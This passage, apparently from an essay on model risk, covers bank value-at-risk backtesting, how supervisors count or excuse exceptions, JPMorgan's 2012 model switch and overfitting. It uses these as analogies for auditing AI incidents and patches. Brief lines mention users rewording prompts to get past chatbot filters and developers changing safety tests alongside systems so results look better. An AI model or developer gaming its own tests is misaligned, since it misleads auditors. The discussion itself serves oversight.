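A less demanding improvement is to count smaller losses too. Campbell simulated a bank that reports only 90% of its true VaR. Kupiec's test of the 1% VaR detected this in 19.4% of one-year samples, while a test that also used the 5% and 10% levels detected it in 35.9%. Moderately bad days are more common than very bad ones, so they provide more evidence each year. Moderate and extreme losses may also have different causes, and a model can misestimate moderate losses but estimate extreme ones correctly.

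### Who has to prove what

Under the 1996 rule, the multiplier rises for a bank in the yellow zone unless the bank can show that it should not. The Basel Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", but it required the bank to prove that its model was sound rather than the supervisor to prove a fault. It gave incentives as the reason. There is also a practical reason, which is that the bank has the model, the positions and the people who understand both, while the supervisor can learn little from the count about what went wrong.

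A bank can support its case by backtesting its trading units separately, which may trace the exceptions to one unit or one part of the model. It should also document and explain every exception, even in a year when it stays in the green zone. The Committee sorted the possible explanations into four groups. The most serious are basic errors, such as an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly or a program dividing by 250 when it should divide by 225. The higher multiplier should apply to these errors, and the supervisor may have to consider banning the model. The other groups are sound models that are too imprecise about some instruments, chance and unexpected market movements, and losses from trading during the day. The multipliers in the 1996 rule's table don't depend on the size of a loss, but the supervisor can take size into account when considering the explanations.

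Documenting each exception as it occurs also makes the bank's explanations more credible. A bank that doesn't have to explain any exceptions until the fifth could choose whichever account of the first four suits it best. If it has already blamed each of those four on bad luck, the supervisor can ask how likely bad luck is to cause five exceptions.

In the red zone, the supervisor should automatically raise the multiplier by one, investigate the cause and require the bank to start improving the model at once. The Committee allowed departures from this rule only in the most extraordinary circumstances. An accurate model reaches ten exceptions in about three years out of 10,000, so an automatic penalty will rarely be unjust. It also means the supervisor doesn't have to negotiate with a bank that has every reason to dispute the result.

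The Basel Committee has since left banks less room to argue in the middle (amber) zone. The December 2019 version of its *Application guidance* still included the passage on the burden of proof, but the later *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* does not. Under the current rule, the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement in that zone. Under the guidance, supervisors are still expected to encourage a bank to present more information before they act, so some discretion seems to remain, though banks and supervisors may disagree about how much. The duty to document and explain every exception has changed from "should" to "must".

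### Missing figures and trading desks

The Basel Committee's current multipliers are half the old ones, but they apply to a different measure of risk, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. As in 1996, five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13% and ten raise it by a third. Backtesting still uses VaR. Banks must now compare VaR both with actual results and with the results they would have had if their positions had not changed, and the higher count of exceptions decides the zone.

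If a bank cannot produce its VaR or its profit or loss for a day, that day counts as an exception. Otherwise, a bank could benefit from a computer failure on a day when it lost heavily. However, the count then mixes bad forecasts with bad record-keeping, and only the bank's explanations can separate them. It is still reasonable to count missing records against the bank, because the bank controls its own records. The same argument would apply to an AI developer whose logs are incomplete.

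The current version also tests individual trading desks, which are groups of traders. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR, or 30 to its 97.5% VaR, in twelve months. The bank must then calculate the desk's capital with the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators. This limits the consequence to the desk where the model failed. The bank as a whole may use its models only while qualifying desks account for at least 10% of its market risk capital requirement.

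These limits are generous. An accurate desk model should average 2.5 exceptions a year at the 99% level and about six at the 97.5% level. By the Committee's probabilities, a model with only 95% coverage, whose losses exceed its 99% VaR five times as often as they should, would have 12 exceptions or fewer in 51.8% of years. The second limit may catch some of these models, but staying within both limits is still weak evidence that a desk's model is accurate. The Committee may have accepted high limits because losing the use of a model is a harsher penalty than a higher multiplier.

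Desks must also pass a test that checks whether the model includes the risks that affect their results. The test compares the daily profit or loss calculated by the risk model with the figure the bank gets by revaluing the same positions in its main systems. A desk fails if the correlation between the two falls below 0.70, or if a measure of the difference between their distributions rises above 0.12.

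To return, an excluded desk must meet a stricter standard than the one it failed, which keeps it from moving in and out with every small change in its results. The correlation must be above 0.80, the difference in distributions must be below 0.09, and the desk must have stayed within the limits on exceptions for the past twelve months. The bank must keep calculating the desk's VaR while the standard formula sets its capital, or it will have no record to show. How long the desk stays out after the bank improves its model depends partly on whether the supervisor lets the bank recalculate old results with the new model.

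Much of this newer regime has had little use so far. In March 2026, US regulators proposed a capital rule that covers market risk, with comments due by June 18 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The proposal builds on the same Basel review of trading rules (Debevoise, 2026). The European Commission announced that it would delay the EU's framework until the end of 2029, though EU governments or the European Parliament could veto the delay (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026).

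Some banks already under the new rules have avoided the tests by not using their own models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that UBS and Bank of Montreal chose the standardised approach. Risk managers expect a softer version of the rules to increase the use of models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). Backtesting is one of many requirements for these models, so the banks' choices do not show that exception counting was the reason. But when banks can use a standard formula instead, difficult tests may reduce the number of models that supervisors can test.

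## When may a counted failure be excused or wiped out by a new model?

A bank with too many exceptions can argue that unusual markets caused them or that it has since replaced the model. Supervisors widely accepted the first argument in March 2020. European supervisors do not accept the second, so the old model's exceptions still count against the bank until they are about a year old.

### What the 1996 rule excuses

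The Basel Committee sorts explanations for exceptions into four groups. Only basic errors should always raise the bank's multiplier. Imprecision affects most models at times, so it should raise the multiplier only if a bank's model seems more prone to it than others. Losses from trading during the day may be weak evidence about the model, but the supervisor should still consider an increase.

The remaining group covers bad luck and changing markets. Prices may swing more than the model predicted, or markets that usually move separately may fall together. The Committee accepted that every VaR model is vulnerable to such changes because it estimates future risk from past prices. It wrote that a higher requirement is generally appropriate when the bank can correct the problem, as opposed to when there is a burst of volatility that nearly all models would have missed.

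This standard depends on fault, which doesn't suit the multiplier's other purpose of correcting a VaR that is too low. If markets become riskier and stay that way, the VaR will remain too low until the model reflects the change, whether or not the bank was to blame.

The increase is normally automatic in the red zone, but the Committee makes one allowance, for markets that change suddenly and lastingly. A sound model can then have many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason, which makes them weaker evidence against it than ten separate failures. The supervisor might require only that the bank update its model for the new conditions as quickly as it can.

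Failures with a common cause qualify for this allowance only if that cause lies outside the model. For example, Waymo's 12 citations for passing school buses would not qualify, because Waymo traced them to one of its own software releases.

### The exceptions of March 2020

Markets changed in this way when COVID-19 spread in early 2020. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a US Federal Reserve staff note, reports 57 exceptions at nine of the largest banks in the first quarter. That averages 6.3 per bank in three months, when an accurate model should have about 2.5 in a year. Losses on loans and bonds exposed to credit risk contributed to 50 of the 57 and interest rates to 32, but no single market accounted for them all.

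Under the normal rule, the banks' multipliers would have risen. US regulators responded in two steps. They first let each bank cap its multiplier at its December 31, 2019 value through September 30, 2020. The cap avoided about $3.3 billion in added capital requirements across the industry, or 9% of the market risk capital that banks would otherwise have needed.

While the cap was in place, the regulators asked banks for data on the causes of their exceptions. They then excluded every exception from March 6 to March 27, 2020. Exceptions outside those three weeks still counted, because the regulators found that most came from month-end valuation changes or from risks particular to one bank.

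### Would another model have done better?

To find out whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues tested how other models would have performed in the same quarter. They built a simple portfolio divided equally between US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds, and ran several standard VaR models on it.

One type, historical simulation, takes its VaR directly from the range of daily results over the previous year. It adjusts slowly, because a few violent days make up only a small part of a year's data. The other type, called GARCH, reacts faster. It forecasts the variance of the next day's result, a measure of how widely it may swing, with the formula

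σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α × ε²ₜ + β × σ²ₜ

Here σ²ₜ is the variance the model forecast for today, and ε²ₜ is the square of the difference between today's actual and expected results. The constants ω, α and β come from fitting the model to past data. A large α makes the forecast rise sharply after a bad day.

| Model | Exceptions in the first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, data and constants updated daily | 6 |
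| GARCH, constants fixed at their 2019 values | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week late | 9 |
| GARCH, constants fixed at their 2019 values and data a week late | 11 |
| Nine large banks' own models on their own portfolios | 6.3 on average |

The banks' models did about as well as the best of these alternatives, although the banks held far more complicated portfolios. Abboud and colleagues concluded that market conditions, more than faulty models, caused the exceptions.

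The comparison makes it unlikely that most of the large banks had unusually bad models, but it has weaknesses. Banks tend to report a higher VaR than necessary, as Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, and a cautious VaR produces fewer exceptions. A bank with six exceptions despite this extra margin may have had a worse model than a benchmark with six exceptions and no margin. An average of 6.3 could also include one bank with three exceptions and another with ten, but the exclusion covered both banks.

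Updating the GARCH benchmark daily reduced its exceptions from nine to six, so a bank could have avoided some failures by keeping its model current. Abboud and colleagues cite separate research that found banks' trading desk models were slow to reflect new information during the crash.

They also argue that the structure of the market itself changed, because the estimate of α rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during March. But the standard errors of those estimates are 0.07 and 0.11. The rise is about as large as this uncertainty, so it is weak evidence of a change.

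An auditor could use the same method after an AI incident by giving comparable systems the inputs on which the first system failed. If most of those systems also fail, the developer looks less careless. But the first system's users are no safer, and the failure still shows how that system will behave if those conditions return.

### Should supervisors excuse failures in a crisis?

The EU needed new legislation to give its supervisors similar powers. *Regulation (EU) 2020/873 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) called backtesting "highly procyclical" in periods of extreme volatility, meaning that it raises capital requirements when banks are already in trouble. The regulation added Article 500c to EU banking law. According to Better Regulation's *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020), supervisors could exclude exceptions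 that occurred between January 1, 2020, and December 31, 2021. They could do this only for individual banks in exceptional circumstances, and only if the exceptions did not result from deficiencies in the bank's model.

The main argument for relief is that the normal penalty can make a crisis worse. Volatile markets raise a bank's VaR, and with it the capital requirement, before anyone counts an exception. The multiplier then raises the requirement again, when the bank may already have lost capital. A bank can meet a higher requirement by lending and trading less, which hurts its customers and may push prices down further. US regulators feared this in March 2020.

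There was also some evidence that the large banks could cope without the extra capital. Their models had failed on the positions they held at the start of each day, but new trades during the day earned enough to cover the losses. But the banks could not have relied on this, because trading volumes had dried up in the 2008 financial crisis.

The argument against relief is that supervisors excuse the most informative failures. A calm year doesn't test how a model reacts to a sudden change in the market, so supervisors may have learned more about this from three weeks in March 2020 than from several quiet years. Banks that expect relief in every crisis also have less reason to build models that adapt quickly.

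The EU's approach to fault seems better designed than the American one, because a bank with a deficient model could not benefit. That condition is hard to apply, though, because a slow model and an extraordinary market can both contribute to the same exception. The EU's period was also much longer. When the law took effect in June 2020, it already covered exceptions that might occur 18 months later, for reasons nobody could yet know.

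The cap on multipliers was a better response than the exclusion because it prevented the immediate rise in capital requirements and left the exceptions in the record. Without the exclusion, the exceptions from March 2020 would have stayed in the 250-day count until about March 2021, so they could have raised multipliers for about six months after the cap expired. If regulators thought that was still too soon, they could have extended the cap. Deleting the exceptions made sense only if they were not evidence against any bank's model, and an average across nine banks cannot show that.

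The EU regulation called for the European Commission to consider making the same flexibility available in future periods of extreme volatility. In exceptional conditions, the newer Basel rules described earlier also let supervisors adjust multipliers and let trading desks keep using models that fail their backtests.

### Exceptions survive the model that caused them

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its guide to internal models, last updated in June (ECB, 2026), explains how it intends to apply EU law but is not itself law. A bank must report each exception, which the guide calls an "overshooting", within five business days. It can withdraw the report later if the exception came from a malfunction in calculating the VaR or the profit or loss. Acceptable reasons include incorrect data, missing trade records and IT errors. Under the newer EU rules,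 the bank must also provide corrected figures showing that there would have been no exception without the malfunction.

The ECB does not accept as an excuse that the loss was only slightly larger than the VaR or that markets moved unexpectedly. A bank also cannot withdraw an exception because it has since corrected the model deficiency that caused it. In that case, according to the guide, "there is no backward adjustment of overshootings".

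These reasons differ in whether the failure really happened. If a clerk entered a trade twice and so recorded a loss that did not exist, the record should be corrected because the model did not fail. Repairing a model that missed a real risk does not change the fact that it failed. The same distinction would work for AI incidents. A developer should be able to remove a mistaken report, such as one about another company's system, but a patch would not be a reason to remove a true one.

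A malfunction that produces a false exception is an acceptable excuse, but if this keeps happening, the ECB may conclude that the bank is not running its model properly and require a plan to fix the problem.

Suppose a bank's model has six exceptions in April and the bank switches to a better model in October. The six exceptions still count until the following April, along with any from the new model. If the new model is accurate, the bank holds more capital than it needs for those six months. This is a cost to a bank that did what its supervisor wanted. But the extra requirement ends without negotiation, and the bank still gains from the repair because it avoids further exceptions.

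### What a restarted count would miss

This drawback is worth accepting because a supervisor who restarted the count with every new model would rarely catch a bad one. A model with 97% coverage instead of 99% has an 87% chance of reaching the five exceptions that put it in the yellow zone if the count runs for the full 250 days.

Now suppose the bank changes the model every 60 trading days, or about 12 weeks, without improving it, and the supervisor starts again from zero each time. The chance of reaching five exceptions in one of these periods is

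1 − Σ C(60, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4

which is about 3.4%. Over four periods, or 240 days, the chance that the bank reaches five exceptions in at least one of them is 1 − 0.966⁴, or about 13%. The model is as bad as before, and four trivial changes have reduced the chance of a penalty from 87% to 13%.

The supervisor could lower the limit. The Committee's method for other sample sizes would start the yellow zone at two exceptions for a 60-day sample. This limit would flag most bad models but also many accurate ones.

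| Method of counting | Chance of flagging an accurate model within a year | Chance of flagging a model with 97% coverage within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One count over 250 days, limit of five | 11% | 87% |
| New count every 60 days, limit of five | 0.1% | 13% |
| New count every 60 days, limit of two | 40% | 96% |

No limit solves this problem, because 60 days provide too little evidence. In that time, an accurate model averages 0.6 exceptions and the worse model averages 1.8, and chance can easily hide the difference.

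Ristea and Mavroudis found that hosted AI models can change much more often than every 12 weeks. If the failure count restarted with each new configuration, few configurations would last long enough for anyone to learn how often they fail.

The calculation assumes that the changes do not improve the model. If a new model is better, the old count overstates its risk, and the supervisor needs another way to tell whether it is better. European supervisors rely on examining the new model before the bank may use it.

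### Approval before use

Under EU law, a bank needs separate permission for any material change to an approved market risk model. The ECB expects the application to include a year of figures showing, as far as possible, how the change would have affected the results. The bank should also run the changed model every day while the ECB investigates it, so the ECB can compare it with the existing model before the change affects the bank's capital. Banks may not divide a large change into several small ones to make it look less important. AI developers could easily divide a large change this way, into small updates that don't individually seem to need a new assessment.

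On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the best-known US guidance on such matters, which dated from April 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, says banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the new guidance. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, though the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of them.

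The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model whose results fall well short of expectations. It has no rule on whether the old model's failures should count against the new one. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need may justify earlier use with closer monitoring or limits. The multiplier for exceptions is in a separate, binding capital rule.

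### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

By January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the creditworthiness of companies. For four days in a row that month, the office's value-at-risk (VaR) exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the entire bank, and staff considered the situation urgent. The breaches meant that the bank could lose more than it had decided to risk, but they did not count as exceptions.

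Instead of reducing the office's positions, its staff hurried a new VaR model through the bank's approval process, according to a letter to regulators from Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the case (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, 2013). They expected the model to reduce the portfolio's VaR by 44%. On the day it took effect, the VaR fell by 50%, and the breaches ended. In the first three months of 2012, the face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion. Under the old model, this larger portfolio would have exceeded both limits.

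In May the bank decided that the new model understated the risk and went back to the old one, which nearly doubled the office's VaR. By December its losses on the portfolio had passed $6.2 billion.

The staff had an argument for changing the model. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who developed the new one, told investigators that losses should have exceeded the old VaR on at least five days in 100, but had not done so once in the previous year. If the old model had been an accurate 95% VaR, the chance of no exceptions in 250 days would have been about three in a million, so it was almost certainly too cautious that year. But that year came before the portfolio tripled, and the lack of exceptions was not evidence that the new model was accurate. The Senate investigators compared the two models over time and found the old one much more accurate.

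The bank also had reasons to doubt the new model before using it. Its internal reviewers approved the model while they still had open questions. Staff entered trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and errors in the data and formulas made the VaR too low. The Senate report, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), adds that the bank did not obtain the OCC's approval "as it should have". When the OCC later examined JPMorgan's models, it found 40 in use that the bank's validation group had rejected.

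Backtesting can eventually expose a model like this one. If results follow a normal distribution and a bank reports half of an accurate 95% VaR, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 21% of days, or about four days in a typical month instead of one. But a bank-wide count of those days may miss a problem in one portfolio, and backtesting works only after the losses have occurred. An approval process can stop the model before they do.

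JPMorgan introduced a third model in September 2012, which lowered VaR by about 20%. The investigators did not look into why the bank introduced it, and the model may have been sound. Levin complained that model changes had altered the bank's reported risk so much in one year without any objection from regulators at the time.

Auditors of AI systems can face the same difficulty if a developer changes its safety tests and its system together. A lower failure rate could then come from a safer system or from easier tests. Running the old and new tests on both versions of the system would show how much of the improvement came from each.

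## Why is refitting a model to its last failure weak evidence that it now works?

After a bad year, a bank usually re-estimates its risk model from data that include that year. The recalibrated model fits the losses the old one missed because the bank chose the new parameters to fit them. An AI developer gets much the same result by retraining a chatbot on the prompts that caused an incident and then testing it on them. Recalibration is sensible, since a bank that never learned from its losses would be worse off. But the good fit is weak evidence that the model will work in the next crisis, as bank regulators found in 2020.

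### Fitting the rules to 2008

Banks had calculated value at risk (VaR) from recent data, so several calm years produced low figures just before the financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2010) reports that most banks' trading losses in the crisis were significantly higher than the minimum capital the old rules required. VaR rose automatically as the crisis months entered the data, but it would fall again once those months dropped out.

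The Committee therefore added a second figure, stressed VaR, which a bank calculates from a continuous twelve-month period of significant financial stress. Banks must hold capital for both. Until 2020 the stressed period almost always came from the 2008 crisis, according to Abboud and colleagues. The newer Basel rules base their main measure of risk, expected shortfall, on stressed conditions alone.

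The COVID-19 crash then tested how well 2008 represented a crisis. Abboud and colleagues found that one-day market moves in March 2020 were larger than those of 2007 to 2009 for 15 of the 18 public benchmarks they list. They also compared the first quarter of 2020 with the severe scenario the Federal Reserve had published on February 6 for that year's bank stress tests. The table gives five of the benchmarks.

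| Market | Worst day, early 2020 | One-in-100 bad day, 2007–2009 | Largest swing, first quarter of 2020 | Federal Reserve's severe scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares (S&P 500) | −12% | −6% | −33.9% | −26% |
| Ten-year US government bond yield, percentage points | −0.21 | −0.17 | −1.34 | −0.60 |
| Extra yield on municipal bonds, percentage points | +0.52 | +0.14 | +2.15 | +0.28 |
| Cost of insuring highly rated corporate bonds | +33% | +10% | +247% | +433% |
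| Securities backed by commercial mortgages | −2.8% | −3.4% | −11.7% | −44% |

Comparing single days exaggerates the difference, because it sets the worst day of 2020 against a loss that markets exceeded on about seven days in 2007–2009. The S&P 500's worst day in 2008 was a fall of about 9%, still well short of the 12% fall in 2020. The banks' capital did not run out either. Regulators multiply a ten-day VaR by at least three, which covers much more than one bad day, so stressed VaR may have been a perfectly good cushion, but it was a poor guide to how bad the worst days of the next crisis would be.

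The scenario was far too mild for municipal bonds and too severe for corporate credit and mortgage securities, as one would expect if its designers had 2008 in mind.

Recalibration helped a little in 2020. The benchmark model that Abboud and colleagues updated daily had fewer exceptions than the same model left unchanged, but the updated model still had about ten times as many as an accurate model should.

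### Why one crisis is a poor guide to the next

Six years before the crash, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, criticised calibrating risk forecasts to the worst past outcome. They ran six standard risk models on the same portfolios and each day divided the highest VaR by the lowest. If the models agree, this risk ratio is close to one.

For the S&P 500, the ratio averaged 1.76 between 1974 and 2012. It peaked at 2.02 during the mild recession of 2001, 6.74 during the 2008 crisis and 9.52 in the crash of 1987. VoxEU's *Model risk*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of an analyst in a crisis whose two models put the risk of one portfolio at $1 and $10. Both models have passed their backtests, and she has no way of telling which is right.

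The ratio uses only the two most extreme models, so one bad model can raise it. It also rises in a crisis partly just because some models react to volatility faster than others. Still, a bank that recalibrates to the worst period relies on the data about which its candidate models disagree most. Danielsson and colleagues warn that this carries the disagreement into calm periods, when it would otherwise be small.

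The models probably performed poorly for two reasons. First, crises are rare, occurring about once every 43 years in a typical OECD country, so a model fitted to 2008 is in effect fitted to one example. Second, the periods before, during and after a crisis differ greatly. The daily volatility of JPMorgan's share price, for example, was 1.0% before the 2008 crisis, 5.2% during it and 2.1% afterwards. A model that treats all three periods as alike will understate the risk before a crisis and overstate it afterwards.

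The other reason is that markets respond to the models. Danielsson and colleagues argue that traders create much of the risk themselves, partly by looking for ways around the controls, whereas most risk models treat a crisis as something that hits the market from outside. If a new rule makes it expensive to hold the assets that proved dangerous last time, banks have a reason to take their risks elsewhere, where the model has no record of trouble.

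This argument applies to some AI incidents more than others. People who want forbidden output from a chatbot will try new wordings when a filter blocks the old one, so the patch changes the inputs the system receives. Children getting off a school bus do not change their behaviour to defeat Waymo's software, so past encounters with school buses should be a better guide to future ones than past attacks on a chatbot are to future attacks.

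### Choosing the best of many attempts

A good fit to the past can also come from luck, if someone tries enough versions and keeps the best. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how easily this happens with trading strategies. A backtest simulates how much money a strategy would have made on past prices. They measure the result by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the yearly volatility of those returns. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero.

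Suppose an analyst tests N unrelated strategies, all of them worthless, on several years of data. Some will do well by chance, and the best will look better the more she tries. For the best of them to have an expected Sharpe ratio no higher than S, she needs a minimum backtest length, in years, of about

[((1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))) / S]²

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With N = 45 and S = 1, the formula gives five years. An analyst with five years of data who tries more than 45 worthless strategies should therefore expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio above 1, which many investors would consider good.

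Bailey and colleagues also generated about four years of random prices and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule for the most profitable one. The winner had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard statistical test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero, although the prices contained no pattern. The test was misleading because it did not account for the other 8,799 attempts.

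The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that none has any merit. Real attempts are usually variations on one idea, so 45 of them count as fewer than 45 independent attempts, and a search can also find something that works. But the correction requires knowing the number of attempts, which Bailey and colleagues say analysts almost never report.

A patch can seem to work by luck. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 80% of the time, and its developer tries ten edits to the instructions, none of which has any effect. If the developer runs the prompt once after each edit, the chance that at least one edit seems to work is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Running the prompt twenty times after each edit would almost rule out this kind of luck, but an edit that passed might still work only on that prompt.

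### Can data support a theory that someone built to fit them?

Philosophers of science have argued about a general version of this problem since the nineteenth century. A theory accommodates the evidence its author built it to fit, and it predicts evidence the author did not use in building it, even if other people already knew about that evidence.

Evidence used to build a theory can still support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports Ronald Giere's argument for the extreme view that such evidence gives no support at all, because it had no chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson replied with a counterexample. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and finds that 30% are black. She concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws strongly support this conclusion, although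 she built it from them. An auditor who estimates a system's failure rate from a random sample of its logs reasons in the same way.

John Worrall takes a more moderate position in *Theory Change in Science*. He argues that evidence counts strongly if it follows naturally from a theory's central idea, without assumptions tailored to fit that evidence. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that the planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. This still supports his theory, because if the theory is right, we should see it whenever the Earth overtakes another planet or another planet overtakes us.

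Worrall adds that data used to work out the details of a theory support that detailed version but not the general idea behind it. In the canteen example, the stew supports the rule it prompted, that groundnuts are peanuts, but not the general idea parents care about, that the assistant now recognises allergens.

Patrick Maher's thought experiment illustrates one reason to give successful predictions more weight than a fit to known results. One person watches 99 coin flips, repeats the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both forecast heads for the 100th flip, but most people would trust the second person more, because she seems to have a method that works.

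Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, connect this to overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the data that will not recur. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. A successful prediction is then indirect evidence that she guarded against it. Someone who can inspect how a developer made a patch needs this indirect evidence less, but most people outside the company cannot inspect this.

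The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes a different standard, severe testing. Data are good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. On this view, whether someone has already used the data doesn't matter in itself. If a patch blocks one exact prompt, rerunning that prompt is a severe test of whether the block is switched on, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot will refuse similar requests.

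Prediction also has a drawback. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that people are less likely to have manipulated or invented data that a theory accommodates than data it predicted, because they can adjust the theory to fit the data instead. By the same reasoning, a developer that has publicly predicted that its patch will work has a motive to manipulate the results, so a successful prediction is stronger evidence if someone else collects them.

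### A list that fits ten failures and a rule that fits eight

Suppose the canteen's assistant has missed an allergen in ten recipes. Eight of them each used a different unfamiliar name for the ingredient, and in the other two a smudge on the scanned page hid the word. The company considers two automatic checks.

Suppose a recipe checker missed allergens in ten recipes, eight because an ingredient had an unfamiliar name and two because the recipe was smudged. It could be patched in two ways. One patch is a list of the eight names and the titles of the two smudged recipes. This is the more flexible model, because such a list can fit any ten failures. The other is a simple rule that looks up every ingredient in a food dictionary and flags anything made from an allergen. It catches the eight unfamiliar names but misses the two smudged recipes, so the list does better on past failures.

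The two checks give different answers for new recipes:

| New recipe | Allergen | List | Dictionary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad with bulgur | Wheat | No warning | Warning |
| Cake with marzipan | Almonds | No warning | Warning |
| Soup with groundnuts, a name on the list | Peanuts | Warning | Warning |
| Newly scanned curry, with the word "peanuts" smudged | Peanuts | No warning | No warning |

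Now suppose that of the next 20 dangerous recipes, 16 have unfamiliar names and four have new smudges. Only four of the unfamiliar names are on the list, so the list catches four recipes, while the dictionary rule catches all 16 with unfamiliar names.

These numbers favour the rule because most of the new recipes use names that the company has not seen. If the canteen repeated last year's menu, the list would be the better check. Fitting every past case doesn't guarantee poor results on new ones. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. But the list would have scored perfectly whatever the ten failures had been, so its score gives no information about the eleventh.

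The company could have found this out without any new recipes by using cross-validation, which means removing one failure at a time, building each check from the other nine, and seeing whether it catches the one left out. The list would have caught none of the ten, because every failure needs its own entry, while the dictionary rule would still have caught eight. That figure slightly overstates how well the rule works, because the company thought of using a dictionary only after seeing the failures.

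### When using the same data twice is legitimate

In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) object to the common view that scientists must never test a model on the data they used to calibrate it. They use Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence favours one hypothesis over another if that evidence is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it does so.

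The probability of the evidence under a hypothesis with adjustable settings is an average over those settings, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Suppose hypotheses A and B each have four equally plausible settings. The observed data have a probability of 40%, 20%, 10% and 10% under the settings of A, which averages 20%. Under B, they have a probability of 40% at one setting and zero at the other three, which averages 10%. The data therefore favour A by two to one, even though A and B fit equally well at their best settings. The same calculation also shows which setting of each is best, so using the data for both purposes doesn't count them twice.

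Steele and Werndl describe a climate study that used past temperatures to estimate how much airborne particles cool the planet. The study also used the same temperatures to show that models with both natural and human influences do better than models with human influences alone. Steele and Werndl consider it entirely proper to use the same data for both purposes.

Their argument shows that a failure used to make a patch can sometimes count as evidence about it. It also explains why the dictionary rule's eight successes are stronger evidence than the list's ten. The rule is one general idea with hardly any settings to adjust, and it could easily have caught fewer.

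Steele and Werndl accept two limits on using past data as evidence. First, evidence that has already made a hypothesis plausible cannot raise its probability again. A detective who suspects a guest because of an earring at the crime scene, for example, cannot then cite the earring as further proof. Second, past data are useless for both calibration and testing if the future does not depend on the past. Holding some data back doesn't help in that case. A bank that had fitted its model to half of the 2008 crisis and tested it on the other half would still have been unprepared for the size of the market moves in 2020. Their later paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), adds that some methods, especially cross-validation, support part of the usual preference for fresh data.

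Passing a retest on the case that prompted a patch is weak evidence that the patch generalises, because a narrow patch should pass too. Suppose an auditor thinks a patch is equally likely to generalise to similar cases or to fix only the original one. The original case might pass 99% of the time if the patch generalises and 97% if it is narrow. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so a pass raises her confidence that the patch generalises from 50% to 50.5%. A related case that the developer has not seen would be a stronger test. If it would pass 90% of the time with a general patch and 40% with a narrow one, the ratio is 2.25, and a pass raises her confidence from 50% to 69%.

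The original case is still worth running. A patch that does nothing would pass it much less often than one that changes something relevant, so a pass is good evidence of a relevant change, and a failure shows that the repair is inadequate. Developers should also rerun the case after later updates, since an old fault can return, as happened when xAI's update brought outdated instructions back into Grok.

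## How much clean running does a fix need before confidence returns?

Ordinary use after a patch includes cases that the developer did not choose, so it can reveal what a retest of the original failure misses. Clean exposure is the number of relevant uses, miles or tests since a patch in which the failure did not recur. The amount an auditor needs depends mostly on how rare the failure was. If the old version failed in one use out of ten, about 30 clean uses are good evidence of an improvement. If it failed in three uses out of 10,000, the auditor may need tens of thousands of clean uses.

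### Claims based on clean trials

If a system fails in a share p of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that the failure rate is below p, with a chance of error of at most a, an auditor needs enough clean uses to bring this figure down to a:

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a 1% chance of error, the formula requires 4,603 trials without a failure. The acceptance test for the reactor shutdown software that Littlewood and Wright discuss required slightly more, 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. The "99% confidence" describes the test, and means that software with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass 4,603 trials only 1% of the time.

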